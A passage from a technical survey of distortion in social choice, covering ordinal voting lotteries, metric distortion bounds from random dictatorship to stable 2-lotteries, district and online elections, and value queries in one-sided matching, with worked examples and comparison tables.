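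The drawback is that the rule often fails to elect an alternative that every voter ranks first. With ten alternatives, it elects such a favourite with a probability of only about 22 per cent. Moving probability from any alternative to another that every voter prefers fixes this and never increases the distortion. But the modified rule is no longer truthful when m is large, because any truthful mechanism that always elects a unanimous favourite has a distortion of at least order m. *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Bhaskar and Ghosh, 2018) gives this bound, which holds even if the mechanism asks for exact utilities. Random dictatorship always elects a unanimous favourite, and its distortion is Θ(m√m).

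### The stable lottery rule

The harmonic rule's distortion still exceeds the lower bound by a factor that grows like √(log m). Ebadian and colleagues removed this factor in 2022 with the *stable lottery rule*, which uses committees as an intermediate step even though only one alternative wins.

With 100 alternatives, the committees have ten members. A lottery over committees is *stable* if, for every alternative a, the expected number of voters who prefer a to every member of the drawn committee is less than a tenth of the electorate. For committees of k members and an electorate of n voters, the limit is n/k.

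A stable lottery always exists, although a single committee that meets this limit may not. The proof uses a game in which one player chooses a committee and an opponent chooses the alternative a. By the minimax theorem, we can let the opponent commit to a lottery first. The first player then fills the committee with k independent draws from that lottery. For any voter, a is one of k + 1 draws from the same lottery, so she strictly prefers it to all the others with probability at most 1/(k + 1). The expected number of unrepresented voters is therefore at most n/(k + 1).

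The rule itself has two steps:

1. With probability 1/2, draw a committee of √m members from a stable lottery and pick one of its members at random.
2. Otherwise, draw one of all m alternatives at random.

For m = 100, let a be the best alternative, with welfare OPT. A voter who prefers some committee member to a gets at least as much utility from that member as from a. A voter who prefers a to the whole committee loses at most 1. The expected number of such voters is at most n/10, so the ten members' total welfare is at least OPT − n/10 in expectation. A random member therefore has expected welfare of at least OPT/10 − n/100. The uniform draw has expected welfare n/100, which offsets the subtracted term. Averaging the two steps gives at least OPT/20, so the distortion is at most 20. For m alternatives, it is at most 2√m.

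| | m = 16 | m = 100 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 129 | 5,001 | 50,000,001 |
| Uniform draw, upper bound | 16 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmonic rule, upper bound | 7.4 | 22.8 | 313 |
| Stable lottery rule, upper bound | 8 | 20 | 200 |
| Any lottery, lower bound | 2 | 5 | 50 |

The stable lottery rule has a better proved guarantee than the harmonic rule only when there are 31 or more alternatives. For a ballot of ordinary length, the harmonic rule's guarantee is at least as good, and the rule is simpler and truthful. In the worst case, plurality does worse than ignoring the ballots and choosing an alternative at random.

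The stable lottery rule's guarantee is more robust, however, because its proof uses only two facts about a voter's utilities, that none exceeds 1 and that they add up to at least 1. The bound of 2√m therefore also holds for unit-range utilities and *approval* utilities, where each alternative is worth either 1 or 0 and at least one is worth 1. Under unit-range utilities, the harmonic rule's distortion rises to order m^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Most of this increase is unavoidable for a truthful mechanism, since Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen proved that no truthful ordinal mechanism can have distortion of lower order than m^(2/3) under these utilities. Lee matched that rate in 2019 with a mechanism that picks an alternative uniformly at random half the time and otherwise picks at random from the top m^(1/3) places of a random ballot.

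Approval utilities don't allow a better rate than √m either. Suppose 100 voters each have a different favourite, and each group of ten voters shares a second choice, which makes 110 alternatives. Any mechanism chooses at least one of the ten second choices with probability at most 1/10. If that alternative's group approves both of its top choices and everyone else approves only their favourite, that alternative has welfare 10 and every other has at most 1. The expected welfare is then at most 1.9, so the ratio is at least 5.2.

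Ebadian and colleagues obtain a much smaller loss for a different objective, *proportional fairness*. For each alternative, divide every agent's utility for it by her expected utility from the lottery, then average these ratios over the agents. The objective is to make the largest average as small as possible. Rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't change her ratios, so no normalisation is needed. If the utilities were known, some lottery would bring the largest average down to 1. With only rankings, some lottery always keeps it below 2(1 + ln 2m), which is 12.6 for 100 alternatives, and no rule can achieve a better rate than log m.

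### Truthful mechanisms that ask for utilities

The number of agents matters again if a mechanism must be both deterministic and truthful, even if agents report exact utilities. Bhaskar and Ghosh proved that the best distortion is then Θ(mn).

The reason is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that it holds for ballots with utilities as well as for rankings. With three or more alternatives, a truthful deterministic mechanism must therefore be a dictatorship unless some alternative can never win. In that case the distortion is infinite, because the excluded alternative may be the only one that anyone values. Under a dictatorship, the winner is worth at least 1/m to the dictator, so the distortion is at most mn. But the dictator may be almost indifferent while the other n − 1 agents all value only one other alternative, which gives a ratio of about m(n −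 1) + 1. With 1,000 voters and ten alternatives, this is 9,991, compared with 51 for plurality, which isn't truthful.

Lotteries avoid the factor n. The harmonic rule is truthful, and Bhaskar and Ghosh showed that no truthful lottery can have a distortion below order √m, even with exact utilities. Asking voters for their utilities could therefore remove at most the harmonic rule's factor of √(log m). Bhaskar and Ghosh constructed truthful lotteries that respond to utilities in ways no ordinal mechanism can, but these don't improve on the harmonic rule's rate.

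The obstacle is the requirement of exact truthfulness. Bhaskar and Ghosh describe a mechanism that allows small gains from misreporting and has distortion close to 1. They also study how voters exaggerate when the alternative with the highest total reported utility wins. Some equilibria are arbitrarily bad, but those that voters reach through natural adjustments to one another's reports have distortion close to 1.

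### Alternatives that arrive one at a time

*Distortion in Online Voting* studies elections in which candidates arrive one at a time, as when a hiring committee must decide about each applicant before meeting the next. All voters are present from the start. After each arrival, they rank the candidates seen so far, and the rule either keeps its current choice or replaces it with the newcomer. It can't return to a candidate it has rejected.

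For deterministic rules, the distortion is at least (2/3)·m·(n − 1/2) when the order of arrival is the worst possible. The proof requires n to be a power of two and m to be at least log₂ n + 2. With eight voters and five candidates, it works as follows:

1. The first two candidates split the voters four to four. Suppose the rule keeps the first.
2. The third candidate becomes the favourite of two of the first candidate's four supporters, and everyone else ranks her last. Whether or not the rule switches, its choice now has two supporters.
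3. The fourth candidate halves this support in the same way, leaving one.
4. The fifth candidate wins over that last supporter, and everyone else ranks her last. The rule must switch, because its current choice is no longer anyone's favourite.

The final choice has one supporter, who may be indifferent among all five candidates, so the total welfare from that choice may be only 1/5. Four voters may want only the second candidate, and the others may value her at about 1/3 each. The worst-case ratio of her welfare to the final choice's is therefore at least 25, while plurality's loss is never more than a factor of 13.5 when all five candidates can be compared at once. With 1,024 voters and 12 candidates, the online lower bound is 8,188 and plurality's upper bound is 73.

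The condition on m matters for large electorates because each arriving candidate can at most halve the winner's support, so a few candidates can't reduce it to one voter out of a million. For smaller m, the paper proves a weaker bound, which works out to m·2^(m−2) + 1 and doesn't depend on n. With five candidates, the bound is 41 whenever the number of voters is a power of two and at least 16.

A simple rule has a distortion of at most (2/3)·m·(n + 1/4), which almost matches the main bound. When a new alternative arrives, the rule switches to it if the current choice is no longer any voter's favourite, or if the new alternative is the favourite of at least a third of the voters and of at least as many voters as the current choice is.

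A lottery can avoid the extra loss completely. Under the harmonic rule, a new candidate never increases the probability of an old one. The online version can therefore keep its current choice with the probability needed to match the new harmonic lottery, and otherwise switch to the newcomer. After every arrival, each candidate has the same probability as if the rule had been applied to all the ballots at once, so the distortion stays at O(√(m log m)). This requires that the order of arrival doesn't depend on the rule's random draws.

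### Voting in districts

In many elections, each district nominates an alternative, and a second rule then chooses among the nominees without using the ballots again. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris proved that with k districts of equal size, the best deterministic distortion rises from Θ(m²) to Θ(km²).

The number of districts matters because a popular compromise may fail to win any of them. Suppose ten districts of 100 voters choose among 20 alternatives, and each district nominates the alternative with the highest welfare there, using exact utilities. In the first district, voters are almost indifferent but slightly prefer a₁. In each of the others, voters value a different local favourite at just over 1/2 and a common alternative x at just under 1/2. The second stage sees ten different nominees and has no information about the strength of their support, so it may pick a₁, whose total welfare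 is about 5. Alternative x has a total welfare of about 455, but no district nominates it. The ratio is about 91. In general, with k districts and m alternatives, it is of order km for any deterministic rule under which a district nominates its voters' unanimous favourite.

Using only rankings adds another factor of m. In the first district, ten alternatives might tie with ten first places each and a₁ win the tie. If a₁'s ten supporters are indifferent between the alternatives and the district's other voters want only their own favourites, a₁ is worth 0.5 instead of 5, and the ratio rises to about 900.

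Randomising only the second stage helps when districts choose nominees using utilities. In the first example, picking a nominee at random gives an expected welfare of about 50, which reduces the ratio from 91 to about 9. Randomising this stage doesn't improve the rate when districts use rankings with a fixed order for breaking ties, because every district may nominate an alternative with weak support.

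Removing the factor k requires the districts to use lotteries. If each district applies the harmonic rule and the second stage picks a district with probability proportional to its number of voters, every alternative has the same chance of winning as in a single national lottery. This is because the harmonic rule depends on one random ballot at a time, and each voter is equally likely to be drawn whether or not her district is drawn first. The stable lottery rule lacks this property. If each district uses it and the second stage picks a nominee at random, the proved bound is O(k√m).

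### Replacing alternatives with features

A bound of √m is of little use when the number of alternatives is practically endless, as in the application that motivates Ge and colleagues, where people rank possible responses from a language model and the rankings guide its training. In their linear model, described earlier, utilities are weighted sums of scores on d features, so the bounds depend on d instead of m. Unit-sum voting is the special case in which every alternative has its own feature, so d = m. Its lower bounds therefore also apply to the linear model, where they are of order √d for lotteries and d² for deterministic rules.

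Plurality does badly in this model because near-identical alternatives can split the vote. Its distortion is Θ(min(m, n)·d), so with many alternatives it again depends on the number of agents. To reduce vote splitting, Ge and colleagues propose *maximum coordinate plurality*, which shortlists one alternative with the highest score on each feature, then holds a plurality vote among these at most d alternatives.

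The proof assumes that the alternatives are varied enough for each agent's weights to be a mixture of the alternatives' score profiles. Each agent's d weights add up to 1, so at least one is 1/d or more. Some alternative must then score at least 1/d on that feature, so the agent's favourite on the short list is worth at least 1/d² to her. The winner gets at least n/d votes, so its welfare is at least n/d³ and the distortion is at most d³. It is an open question whether a deterministic rule can achieve d².

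For lotteries, Ge and colleagues adapt the stable lottery rule. They use committees of √d members and replace the uniform draw, which duplicates could skew, with a lottery whose average scores are as even as possible across the features. This lottery guarantees a welfare of at least n/d, and the combined rule has a distortion of at most 2√d. With 16 features and a million alternatives, the distortion bound is 8, whereas 2√m would be 2,000.

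The harmonic rule, which worked for strategic voters, sequential arrivals and districts, fails here because adding many copies of a bad alternative draws probability away from the good ones without changing anyone's utility for them. Its distortion therefore cannot be bounded in terms of d alone.

The guarantee of 2√d requires the designer to know every alternative's scores. Without them, a lottery over committees of 2d members still gives a distortion of at most 4d, or 64 in the example with 16 features. It is not known whether a deterministic rule without access to the scores can have a bound that depends only on d. Both guarantees assume that the features capture everything agents care about. If the features leave out something that matters to many agents, a small d no longer limits the loss.

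## Elections where cost is distance

With unit-sum utilities, plurality could lose a factor of 51 on ten projects, and Copeland's rule had no finite guarantee. Under a different assumption about utilities, a rule can guarantee a distortion of at most 3 for any number of voters and candidates. As in matching with distance costs, voters and candidates are points in an unknown space, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Distortion compares the expected total distance from the voters to the winner with the lowest possible total. The space might be a map or a set of political positions on issues such as taxes and policing. Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl introduced this model in 2015, drawing on older spatial models in political science.

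The model allows every possible set of ballots. For any rankings, we can choose distances between 1 and 2 that match them, and these distances satisfy the triangle inequality because any two add up to at least 2. The model restricts only how strong the preferences behind the rankings can be.

### Three times the best, from one random ballot

Random dictatorship already achieves a factor of 3, and the proof takes two lines. Let a* be the best candidate, and suppose the rule draws voter v, whose favourite is t. For any voter u,

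d(u, t) ≤ d(u, a*) + d(a*, v) + d(v, t) ≤ d(u, a*) + 2·d(v, a*).

The first step uses the triangle inequality twice. The second holds because v is at least as close to her favourite as to a*. Averaging over all voters u and all draws v shows that the expected average distance to the winner is at most D + 2D = 3D, where D is the average distance to a*.

The bound is slightly loose when u and v are the same person, since she then gets her own favourite. Anshelevich and Postl (2016), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, obtain the exact bound, 3 − 2/n. Suppose x and w are 2 kilometres apart, 99 of 100 voters live at x, and the last lives halfway between x and w and votes for w. The total distance is 1 kilometre for x and 199 for w. Random dictatorship picks w one time in 100, so its expected total distance is 0.99 + 1.99 = 2.98 kilometres, which is 3 − 2/100 times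 the minimum.

### Why a stake can't stay hidden

If costs need not be distances, the loss can be unbounded even with two voters. In an example from *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (Sun and Zhu, 2026), voter A has cost 0 for candidate 1 and a tiny cost, say 0.001, for candidate 2. Voter B has cost 1 for candidate 1 and 0 for candidate 2. The ballots tie, but electing candidate 1 costs 1,000 times as much as electing candidate 2, and this ratio grows without limit as the tiny cost approaches 0.

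These costs can't be distances. A is at the same point as candidate 1 and 0.001 away from candidate 2, so the two candidates are 0.001 apart. B is at the same point as candidate 2, so her distance from candidate 1 must also be 0.001, but her cost for that candidate is 1.

More generally, if one voter is 1,000 closer to x than to y, then x and y are at least 1,000 apart, so every other voter's distances to x and y add up to at least 1,000. A voter who is indifferent between the two must be at least 500 from each. The bound of min(n, m) depended on a lone resident who gains 1,000 while her 99 neighbours hardly care, which can't happen in this model. Distances constrain one another in the same way in a matching, but displaced agents can still make the loss grow with n.

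### The limit for deterministic rules

Suppose x and y are again 2 kilometres apart, half the voters prefer x and half prefer y, and a deterministic rule picks y. The supporters of x might all live at x, while the supporters of y live almost exactly halfway between x and y. The average distance is then about 1/2 kilometre to x and 3/2 kilometres to y, which is 3 times as far. If the rule picks x instead, swapping the roles of x and y gives the same ratio.

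A fair coin has an expected cost of 1 here, so its ratio is 2, and no lottery can do better on these ballots. In the unit-sum example, the two totals also differed by a factor of 3, but the coin's ratio was only 3/2. Randomizing is less effective for costs than for benefits because the average of 1 and 3 is twice the smaller number, which is the best cost, but two thirds of the larger, which is the best benefit.

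With two candidates, Anshelevich and Postl achieve a distortion of at most 2, however the votes split, by choosing each candidate with probability proportional to the square of its vote count. When 99 voters prefer x and one prefers w, this rule picks w about once in 9,800 elections, and the ratio in the earlier example falls from 2.98 to 1.02. Anshelevich and Postl also achieve 2 with any number of candidates if all voters and candidates lie on a line.

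The worst cases occur only when voters barely prefer their favourite to their second choice. If each voter's favourite is at most half as far from her as her second choice, the bound on random dictatorship's distortion falls from 3 to 2.5. It falls below 2 if every voter is at the same point as her favourite, as when a committee elects one of its own members and each ranks herself first.

### Plurality Veto

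For five years, no one knew whether a deterministic rule could achieve a distortion of 3. Anshelevich and his coauthors proved that Copeland's rule has distortion at most 5 and conjectured that 3 was possible. Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang lowered the best known bound to about 4.24 in 2019, and Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved the conjecture in 2020. Two years later, Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe found a much simpler rule, *Plurality Veto*. In Ye's description (*Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, 2026), each candidate starts with one point for each voter who ranks them first. The voters then take turns, in any order, and each removes a point from the candidate they like least among those that still have points. The candidate who loses the last point wins.

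Take five voters and four candidates:

- Voter 1 ranks a, b, c, d.
- Voter 2 ranks a, b, d, c.
- Voter 3 ranks b, c, d, a.
- Voter 4 ranks c, b, d, a.
- Voter 5 ranks d, b, c, a.

Candidate a starts with two points and the others with one each, so a would win under plurality. Under Plurality Veto, with the voters in numerical order:

1. Voter 1 removes d's only point.
2. Voter 2 removes c's only point.
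3. Voters 3 and 4 each remove a point from a, which now has none.
4. Voter 5 has only b left to veto, so b wins.

The proof of the factor 3 reuses the inequality for random dictatorship. Each point came from a voter's first choice, so each veto pairs the voter v who removes a point with the voter u who supplied it. The winner still had points when v cast the veto, so v likes the winner at least as much as u's favourite. The distance from v to the winner is therefore at most the distance from v to u's favourite, which is at most d(v, a*) + 2·d(u, a*). Each voter appears once as v and once as u, so summing over all pairs shows that the winner's cost is at most three times the cost of a*. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, note that the analysis of every known deterministic rule with distortion 3 uses such a pairing.

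The guarantee is a weaker reason to use the rule than it seems. If the same five voters take their turns in the order 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the winner is c, although four of the five prefer b to c. Both b and c are within a factor of 3 of the optimum in every space that fits the ballots. Kizilkaya and Kempe removed the dependence on order in a second rule, *Simultaneous Plurality Veto*, in which all voters reduce the scores continuously and at the same speed. It elects b on these ballots. Neither rule can elect a candidate whom nobody ranks first, however popular she is as a second choice.

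That matters in the example of the library that 900 voters all rank second, behind nine projects with 100 supporters each. The library could be at the centre of town, with each project at the end of its own 2-kilometre road and its supporters halfway along. Every voter is then 1 kilometre from the library and from her own project, and 3 kilometres from the other eight. The total distance is 900 kilometres for the library and 2,500 for any project, a ratio of about 2.8. With more roads, the ratio approaches 3. Choosing the library risked an infinite loss under unit-sum utilities, but here rejecting it can increase the total distance by nearly the full factor of 3.

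### Lotteries that beat 3

The example with the roads also shows that every rule that always elects somebody's favourite loses a factor close to 3, even if it draws lots, so reweighting first choices can't improve random dictatorship. Rules that use only the share of voters who prefer each candidate to each other candidate can't do better than 3 either. These two classes include most familiar voting rules. The fair coin's lower bound of 2 isn't attainable in general. Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan raised it to 2.11264 in 2022 with a family of elections in which the number of candidates grows.

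In 2024, Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Kangning Wang and Hongxun Wu gave the first lottery with distortion below 3, achieving 2.753. One ingredient was the *maximal lottery*, which dates from the 1960s. It picks a candidate at random so that, for every rival, a random voter prefers the rival to the candidate picked with probability at most one half. If one candidate beats every other in a majority vote, as b does in the example with five voters, the maximal lottery always elects that candidate. Its distortion is 3, but its worst cases differ from those of other rules, so mixing it with them can bring the distortion below 3.

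In August 2026, Ye and Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, independently lowered the bound to 5/2 with a simpler mixture. Half the time their rule uses a maximal lottery. Otherwise it runs Simultaneous Plurality Veto and picks each candidate with probability proportional to her average score over the whole process. For the five voters, this second lottery elects b with probability 0.36, a with probability 0.27 and the other two with probability about 0.19 each, so the mixture elects b with probability 0.68.

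To see why equal parts work, let r be the share of voters who rank some candidate above another that is more than a distance t closer to the best candidate, a*. Each of these voters must be more than t/2 away from a*, so a larger r means a higher minimum average cost for a*. In the worst-case spaces, adding up r over all distances t gives exactly twice that average cost. The extra cost of a lottery is a similar sum. Its terms are at most the smaller of r and 1/2 for the maximal lottery, and at most r² for the veto lottery. The maximal lottery has the larger bound when r is small, and the veto lottery does when r is close to 1. The average of the two bounds is at most 3r/4, so the extra cost is at most 1.5 times the best cost, and the total is at most 5/2 times the best cost. Ye proved that no other weighting of the two lotteries, even one that depends on the ballots, guarantees less than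 5/2.

### Stable lotteries and the current bound

The next improvements replaced mixtures with a single lottery. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, start from a variant of the stable lotteries used to pick committees in the unit-sum model. In a stable 2-lottery, a random voter prefers any given rival to both of two independent draws from the lottery with probability at most 1/3.

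For the five voters above, always electing b doesn't meet this condition, because two of the five prefer a to b, and 2/5 is more than 1/3. The stable 2-lottery elects b with probability 0.8 and a with probability 0.2. If three candidates are drawn from this lottery, with repeats allowed, and a random voter picks her favourite of the three, she picks a exactly 20 per cent of the time, the same as in the lottery itself. The proof of the distortion bound relies on this property. Some voters contribute too much to the lottery's cost for any bound to hold for each voter separately, but corrections based on the two experiments, a single draw and a voter's favourite of three, cancel out when summed over all voters.

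Voters at the same point as a* can raise distortion sharply because they add nothing to the cost of a* and a great deal to the cost of every other candidate. Under a maximal lottery, they can make up half the electorate while a* has no chance of winning, which is how the lottery's distortion reaches 3. When a stable 2-lottery leaves out a*, they can make up at most a third of the electorate.

Even then the distortion can be 7/3. Suppose a quarter of the voters are at a*, and the lottery is uniform over many other candidates, all at distance 2 from a*. Each remaining voter is at distance 3 from a random third of these candidates, which she ranks below a*, and at distance 1 from a* and the other candidates, which she ranks above a*. A random voter prefers a* to both draws with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3, so the lottery is stable without a*. The average cost is 0.75 for a* and 1.75 for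 the lottery. Cai and colleagues proved that the distortion is never higher than 7/3. Using three draws against the rival also gives 7/3, but with a very large number of draws the rule approaches random dictatorship and the distortion rises back towards 3.

*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) makes the number of draws random. Its lottery is stable on average when the rival faces 1, 2, 9 or 10 draws with fixed probabilities, and has distortion at most 2.1441. A later version lowers this bound to about 2.136, close to the best that lotteries of this type can achieve.

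Cai and colleagues generalised the contest further. For each voter, let r be the probability that she prefers the rival to a single draw from the lottery. She then prefers the rival to both of two draws with probability r². They replace r² with another increasing function of r, chosen to minimise distortion, and use the lottery that gives the strongest rival the smallest chance of winning. Their function rises steeply near r = 1, which heavily penalises the lottery for passing over a candidate whom many voters prefer to almost any candidate it might elect. The resulting distortion is at most 2.1248. A computer-checked proof shows that the lowest distortion this family of rules can achieve is between 2.12465 and 2.12466, about 0.012 above the general lower bound. Closing that gap therefore requires either another kind of rule or a harder example that raises the lower bound.

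AI models did much of this work. Cai and colleagues write that they began by asking how stable lotteries perform, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the 7/3 bound and came up with the idea of cancelling corrections. When asked to generalise, it lowered the bound to 2.236 and then 2.137. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, determined the optimum for the family with an intricate argument. They spent several weeks simplifying the proofs with the models' help, and published a slightly weaker bound than the optimum, 2.1248, so that people could read the proof. GPT-5.6 Sol also produced Shah's proofs under his guidance, and he verified them himself.

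In November 2026, Seddighin and Seddighin still listed 2.1248 as the best upper bound. Their own result addresses the practical complaint that such lotteries may give some chance to many candidates, including ones most voters find unacceptable. They proved that a lottery over just two candidates can always achieve a distortion below 3. The improvement is so small that one would have to take the logarithm of its reciprocal more than 4,000 times in a row to get down to 1. No two-candidate lottery can guarantee a distortion below 7/3, but a simple one achieves 7/3 if half the voters share a favourite.

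### Short ballots

Some rules have no constant bound. Plurality's distortion is 2m − 1 for m candidates, because similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose 1,000 voters give ten candidates 100 first places each, and w wins the tie. The other nine candidates and their 900 supporters might all be at one point, with w 2 kilometres away and w's supporters halfway between. The total distance is then 100 kilometres for any of the nine and 1,900 for w, which is 19 times as far. In general, the ratio is at most 2/s − 1, where s is the winner's share of first places. A plurality winner with 40 per cent of the vote is therefore within a factor of 4 of the best candidate.

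No other way of counting first choices improves on 2m − 1 without a lottery. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, proved that a deterministic rule that sees only k positions of each ranking has a distortion of at least (2m − k)/k, whichever positions they are. An adaptation of Copeland's rule comes within a constant factor of this when voters rank their top k. Sun and Zhu found the exact values for ballots with two places:

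| Candidates | First choice only | Top two | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 3.83 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 4.12 | 3 |
| 6 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 19 | 9 | 3 |

With six or more candidates, the value for two places is m − 1, so letting voters list a second choice roughly halves the worst-case loss. Sun and Zhu mention New York City, where voters can rank five candidates, and San Francisco, where they can rank ten.

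Kempe gives a lottery that uses only voters' first choices and has a distortion of at most 3 − 2/m, the best possible with that information. He concludes that a designer can have any two of low distortion, short ballots and a deterministic outcome, but not all three. The stable 2-lottery uses only aggregate data on how often each candidate is the favourite within each group of three, and no rule limited to this information can beat its distortion of 7/3.

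### Whether costs behave like distances

Kempe argues that the designer of a rule needn't know which space is right, because a rule with low distortion performs well in every space that fits the ballots. The argument responds to the objection that nobody knows what the space is, or whether voters could report a distance in it. Cai and colleagues treat the bound more as evidence that a rule doesn't behave unreasonably than as a description of voters. They also cite a 2018 result by Ashish Goel, Reyna Hulett and Anilesh Krishnaswamy that extends the guarantee beyond total cost. A rule within a factor D of the lowest average cost is within a factor D + 2 of the optimum for a wide range of other objectives, including the cost to the worst-off voter.

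This defence works when the space is unknown, but not when no space fits the voters' real costs. Distance represents ideology reasonably well. If two candidates differ greatly, a voter between them will probably dislike both, as the triangle inequality requires. Private benefits often don't work this way. Suppose 50 voters live by a river and have a cost of 0 if the town builds a flood barrier and 100 if it builds a park. The other 50 live on a hill, are hardly affected either way and slightly prefer the park. In the metric model, the barrier and the park must be at least 100 apart, so the hill residents must have a cost of about 50 or more whatever the town builds.

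This extra cost makes the ratio look acceptable. If each hill resident has a cost of about 50, the total is 7,500 for the park and 2,500 for the barrier, a factor of 3. Their real costs are close to zero, which makes the totals about 5,000 for the park and almost nothing for the barrier, so the factor has no limit. The river residents lose the same 5,000 in both calculations. A shared space also makes a unit of distance count equally for every voter, which assumes the comparison between people that Robbins objected to. That comparison may be justified in a vote on where to put a school, where the distances are in kilometres. But if a minority could lose their homes, a factor of 3 under metric costs is little guide to what they stand to lose.

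## What a few numbers add to the rankings

The town with 100 residents could lose 99 per cent of its possible welfare because the ballots didn't show which resident had 1,000 to gain. One value query to each resident, asking for her exact utility for the project she ranks first, would have identified that resident. In matching, a deterministic rule that has everyone's complete ranking can achieve a distortion of order √n with two value queries per agent, even when utilities are unrestricted. With rankings alone, achieving that rate requires both a lottery and normalised utilities.

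### One question about the favourite

Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* that a rule has no guarantee unless its first query to an agent is about her favourite item. Suppose three tenants all rank an attic first, and the rule asks one of them only about the cellar. She may value the attic at nothing if she gets it, or at any amount if she doesn't.

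If every agent reports the value of her favourite item, the rule can give the agent with the highest reported value her favourite and assign the other items arbitrarily. That value is at least 1/n of the sum of all the reported values. No matching can be worth more than that sum, so the distortion is at most n.

With one query per agent, no deterministic rule can achieve a better rate. If all agents submit the same ranking and value the top item at 1, asking them about that item provides no more information than assuming unit-range utilities. The earlier example for those utilities then applies, where the chosen matching is worth 1 and another is worth n − 1. A query about the favourite reveals how much an agent values it, but not how quickly her utilities fall further down the list.

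### Choosing the next question

Also asking all agents about their second choices would help little. If all agents in that example also value the second item at 1, the rule can secure a welfare of 2 instead of 1, while the best matching may still be worth n − 1. The queries need to cover different positions in different agents' rankings.

Ebadian and Shah choose the questions with a serial dictatorship in which up to k agents may take the same item. For λ queries per agent, the algorithm works as follows:

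1. Ask each agent for her utility for her favourite item.
2. Line the agents up from the highest answer to the lowest, and set k to n divided by n^(1/λ). In turn, each agent takes her favourite among the items that fewer than k agents have taken.
3. Ask each agent for her utility for the item she took.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the latest answers to order the agents and dividing k by n^(1/λ) each time, until every agent has answered λ queries.
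5. For each agent and item, find the highest answer she gave about that item or one she ranks below it. This is her *guaranteed value* for the item, or zero if there is no such answer. Choose the matching with the highest total guaranteed value.

The items agents take in step 2 are used only to determine the next questions, and the agents don't keep them. With 10,000 agents and four queries, k starts at 10,000, so every agent can take her favourite item, and then falls to 1,000, 100 and 10.

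Four tenants and two queries are enough to show the steps. All four tenants rank the rooms in the order of the columns, but the rule doesn't know these utilities:

| | Attic | Balcony room | Cellar | Box room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tenant 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tenant 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Tenant 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first answers are 10, 8, 6 and 4. In the second round k is 2, so tenants 1 and 2 take the attic and tenants 3 and 4 take the balcony room. Tenants 1 and 2 repeat their first answers, tenant 3 values the balcony room at 6, and tenant 4 values it at 0. The best matching for the guaranteed values gives tenant 1 the attic and tenant 3 the balcony room, for a welfare of 16. With only the first answers, the rule might have put tenant 3 in the box room and achieved 10. The optimal welfare is 22, with tenant 1 in the balcony room, tenant 2 in the attic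 and tenant 3 in the cellar. The algorithm misses this matching because it never queries tenant 1's value for the balcony room.

### Why two queries lose at most a factor of 200

With 10,000 agents and two queries, k is 100 in the second round. Let A be the sum of the first answers, B the sum of the second answers and W the total guaranteed value of the final matching. The true welfare is at least W.

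In the second round, at most 100 agents took any one item. We can therefore divide the agents among 100 matchings, each of which gives its agents the items they took. The best of these matchings is worth at least B/100, and the final matching is at least as good, so B is at most 100W. By the same argument for the first round, A is at most 10,000W.

Some agents like the item they took in the second round at least as much as their item in the best matching. These agents' utilities in the best matching add up to at most B, and so to at most 100W.

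Each remaining agent would rather have had her item from the best matching, but 100 agents ahead of her in the line had already taken it. Those 100 agents all gave first answers at least as high as hers. The best matching gives every agent a different item, so these groups of 100 don't overlap. The remaining agents' first answers therefore add up to at most A/100, which is at most 100W. None of these agents values any item more than her favourite, so they too contribute at most 100W to the best matching. Its total welfare is then at most 200W.

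With λ queries, the same argument splits the agents into λ groups, each of which contributes at most n^(1/λ) times W. The distortion is therefore at most λ·n^(1/λ):

| Queries per agent | Best possible rate | Guarantee for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unbounded | none |
| 1 | Θ(n) | 10,000 |
| 2 | Θ(√n) | 200 |
| 3 | Θ(n^(1/3)) | 65 |
| 4 | Θ(n^(1/4)) | 40 |

For comparison, the bound for random serial dictatorship with 10,000 agents is 165, but it holds only for normalised utilities and in expectation.

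Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020) proved a lower bound of order n^(1/λ)/λ in *A Few Queries Go a Long Way*, using agents with identical rankings, so the rates in the table are the best possible. Normalising the utilities can't improve these rates much. Even if each agent's utilities add up to 1, the distortion with λ queries is at least of order n^(1/(λ+1)), which λ + 1 queries achieve without normalisation.

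Additional queries eventually stop improving the guarantee. For 10,000 agents, λ·n^(1/λ) is lowest at nine queries, where it is about 25. A different method achieves constant distortion with order log² n queries per agent. Ebadian and Shah cite a 2023 result by Ioannis Caragiannis and Karl Fehrs that constant distortion requires at least order log n queries per agent, and the exact number is an open question.

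Amanatidis and colleagues had already achieved distortion of order √n with two queries per agent in 2022. In the second round of their mechanism, the agents may line up in any order, so the rankings alone determine both questions and each agent can answer them together. Ebadian and Shah order the agents by their answers, which allows further rounds, but each round must wait for the previous answers. The 2022 mechanism guarantees distortion of at most 1 + 2√n, or 201 for 10,000 agents. It also extends to pairing agents with each other and to a problem closely related to kidney exchange.

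Far less information is enough when agents on both sides have preferences and the result must be a *stable matching*, in which no two agents prefer each other to their assigned partners. According to *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026), one query per agent gives a distortion of 2, and getting below 2 is difficult even with many more queries.

### Queries in elections

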